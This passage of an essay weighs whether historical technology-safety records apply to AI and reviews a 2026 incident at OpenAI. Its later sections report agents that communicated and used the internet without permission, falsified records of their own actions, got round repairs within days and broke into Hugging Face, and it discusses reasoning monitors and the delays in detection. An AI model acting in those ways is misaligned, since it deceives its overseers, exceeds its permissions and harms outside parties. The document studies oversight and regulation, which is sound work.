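Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the worry that competition will make companies careless. They point out that it has done so before, in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost, and they stopped once regulation made them bear it themselves. This argument is better than a bare list of successes because it explains why safety improved.

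The improvement often came late, though. The US Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, by which time exploding boilers had killed more than 2,000 people. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a less successful example, social media, where they say companies have arguably neglected safety and regulators have been slow to act, partly because it is so hard to prove that a news feed caused a particular harm. Some uses of AI will have the same problem.

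In their essay, they assume that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for familiar patterns to apply unless there is specific evidence against it, but they don't try to carry over a success rate such as the 40%. They write that there is "no useful reference class" for estimating AI risk, and they consider the probabilities people quote to be personal judgements. So two of the best-known defenders of applying history to AI use it to learn how things go wrong and which remedies work.

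Heninger uses history to show that people can halt a technology without wrecking society. After 1978, hardly anyone started building a nuclear power plant in the United States for 35 years because regulation had made new plants too expensive, but the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that construction would nearly stop might have expected a war or an economic collapse. Most of the pauses he found have lasted about 50 years.

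Heninger says that effective bans take a concerted effort. His list of pauses, like other lists of successes, can't show how likely people are to stop AI. AI is also more tempting than nuclear power in one respect, because a company can start selling a model soon after training it, while a power plant takes many years to build and pay for itself.

### "AI is different"

A forum post from June 2026 complained that people worried about AI dismiss this sort of evidence by saying AI is different. When told of a danger that people controlled, they answer that a superintelligence would be more capable than anything people have controlled before. When told of a bottleneck, such as the supply of chips, they answer that a clever enough system would find a way round it. Since the system doesn't exist yet, they can assume it has whatever abilities would support their argument, and no observation can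 prove them wrong.

The claim that AI is different, made with no further argument, is hard to disprove. But the opposite assumption can be just as hard to disprove if its defenders treat every failure as the usual trouble with a new technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. The label is therefore less comforting than it sounds. oliviahelens also points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects could arrive gradually even if AI is not continuous with past technologies.

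Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the main disputes about AI's future are really philosophical disagreements about how technology changes. That may be true of forecasts about superintelligence, but people can check some of the differences now:

| Claimed difference | Evidence by late 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can hide their failures | Agents falsified some records of their own actions | Monitoring keeps catching such attempts early, even as models improve |
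| AI systems can find ways round a repair | Agents were communicating again within three days of one repair | Repairs hold for years, as they usually do in aircraft |
| Dangerous abilities spread quickly | Rivals match leading systems within months | The gap grows to several years |

Unlike a jet engine, an AI system might try to get around a fix. AI is also improving so quickly that developers have little time to learn from one model before they build a more capable one. If the evidence in the table's last column starts to appear, people who say AI is different should become less confident. If it doesn't, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the evidence they said would change their assumption.

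### AI's own record so far

AI is an unresolved case. Nobody has lost control of an AI system in a way that did large or irreversible harm, so this danger does not count as a failure even by the strict standard, but nobody has brought it under control either. However, it is already possible to examine how people have responded to early warnings.

The response to the first signs in 2026 was poor. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, exercises in April and June 2025 had already shown that AI monitoring and plans for responding to a loss of control lagged well behind what the models could do. In late May 2026 an OpenAI team saw an agent communicating and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who later dealt with the problem didn't know how serious it was. Security staff made repairs after an outage in early July,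 and testing resumed. OpenAI didn't uncover the full problem until an alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs. It had software for monitoring agents' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the version it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though by late August its staff knew what to look for.

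OpenAI learned faster once the harm was done. It paused some training, delayed its largest planned training run, and began to require monitoring for tests like these. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is repeated correction, and it followed far less harm than the loss of two airliners full of people. But the company acted only after a failure, although it could have learned much the same lesson from the exercises a year earlier.

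OpenAI had also promised to halt development if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger, until its safeguards met a matching standard. When the attack became public, a reporter asked whether this model had reached that level, and OpenAI didn't answer, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. It is hard to judge whether a company has kept such a promise if the company also decides when the promise applies.

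The disclosures were more encouraging. OpenAI published a detailed account and let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report what they learned in six days at its offices, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But as Platformer noted, no law required OpenAI to reveal so much, whereas air accident investigators don't need an airline's permission. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, the research group that employs two of the three investigators, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers examine or review the worst. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the most open company may look the most dangerous, as happens with countries that report their laboratory accidents.

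Some American states have begun to require more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, and an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, so lawmakers there acted on warnings without waiting for a disaster, and far more quickly than governments responded to leaded petrol.

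The three laws mostly help people find out about failures, which is one of the conditions for correcting them, but they put less pressure on a company to stop. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but these cover everything from deepfakes to rogue AI, so their number doesn't show how well states are handling the danger.

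Rules can also go out of date before anyone breaks them. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) describes this problem in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that used more than a set amount of computing power and cost over $100 million to train. If the cost of computing halved every year, a model that cost $400 million to train would cost less than $100 million in just over two years, and the bill would no longer cover it even though it would be just as dangerous. New York's revenue test avoids this problem, but it would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.
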